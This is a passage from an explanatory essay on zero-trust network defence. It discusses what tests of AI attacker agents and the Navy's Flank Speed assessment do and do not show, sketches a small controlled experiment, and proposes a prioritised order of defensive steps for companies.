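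These demonstrations don't measure how often an intruder would succeed. The guide says access to one resource "will not provide them with any advantage" in reaching others nearby. That is true only if the company has found and closed the links between them. The guide recommends periodic tests that include both authorised and unauthorised requests between services. A company can run these tests automatically every night and use exercises to look for routes the tests don't cover.

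The US Navy's cloud service Flank Speed, which has more than 560,000 users, has one of the best published results. Assessors tested it for a month in spring 2024, according to HSToday's *The Navy’s Flank Speed Service Sets New Standard for Zero Trust*, which reprints the Navy's announcement. Flank Speed met all 91 of the Defense Department's target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. The assessment included penetration testing in which attackers and defenders worked together, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire. But the announcement counts completed activities, and a reviewer should also ask how many systems a tester could reach from one compromised account, which it doesn't report.

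### Comparing a network with and without a defence

A controlled study would run the same attacker against the same network many times, with one defence on in half the runs and off in the rest. None of the tests described so far did this. NIST's builds differ in vendor, design and scope at once. DOT&E reports that red teams have difficulty where well-trained staff actively defend environments that use zero trust concepts, but the difficulty could come from the staff, the design or both. Mamun and colleagues changed how much direction the AI attacker received, not which defences it faced.

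These tests therefore don't measure how much a control such as microsegmentation reduces an AI attacker's chance of success. Mamun and colleagues identify a critical gap in research on how AI agents perform against defences that respond to them. AISI said in April that it planned to add real-time incident response to its ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy still had no responders, and comparing runs with and without them would be valuable.

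A company can do a small version of this on a copy of its own network. Suppose an AI tester succeeds in 5 of 6 runs without a new segment boundary and in 2 of 6 with it. This is weak evidence that the boundary helps, because if it made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time. With the same proportions in 18 runs each (15 successes against 6), that probability drops to 0.3%. All 36 runs would cost about $6,000 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, plus the work of rebuilding the network each time. The result would apply only to that network and that attacker.

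### An order of work for a company that can't do everything

DOT&E observed that even partial use of zero trust principles could help military commands keep working through an attack, provided that experienced staff defended them. A company with limited money and staff should therefore not be put off by the length of the official plans. It should keep patching internet-facing systems throughout, and otherwise work in this order:

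1. **Run a short exercise** from one laptop, one build job and one supplier's grant. It takes days and shows which permissions matter before the company buys anything.
2. **Make recovery independent of the identity provider.** Backups and emergency accounts that work without it limit the damage even if every later step fails.
3. **Cut the routes from ordinary principals** to the identity provider, its signing keys, the secret store and the backups. An intruder who controls any of these can undo most other defences.
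4. **Replace the most powerful long-lived credentials,** and give administrators device-bound passkeys. The company should rank credentials by what they open, since a few of them usually account for most of the risk.
5. **Plant decoy credentials and automate the ending of sessions.** Both are cheap, and they cover routes that the company hasn't found yet.
6. **Narrow the remaining suppliers' grants and AI agents,** starting with agents that read text from outside.
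7. **Extend segmentation and token binding to everything else.** This is the most expensive step, and each system adds only a little protection.

This differs from the order in NIST's guide, where Borchert and colleagues begin with a complete inventory. They have a good reason, since a company may leave any system it overlooks unprotected. But a full inventory can take many months, and the routes to the identity provider are worth closing as soon as someone finds them, while the inventory continues.

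The best argument against this order is that many thieves want data rather than control of the network. The Salesloft Drift intruder needed only a supplier's tokens, not the victims' identity providers, secret stores or backups. A company that followed the list strictly could lose its most valuable records while still working on the third step.

The objection is right for companies that keep their most sensitive records in a cloud service that suppliers can read. They should narrow those suppliers' grants before doing anything else on the list. At most other companies, an intruder who controls the identity provider can get the same records and may also be able to stop the company from recovering, so they should deal with the routes to the identity provider first. The exercise in the first step helps a company decide which to do first. If the tester can use the supplier's grant to export customer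 records in bulk, the company should start with that grant.
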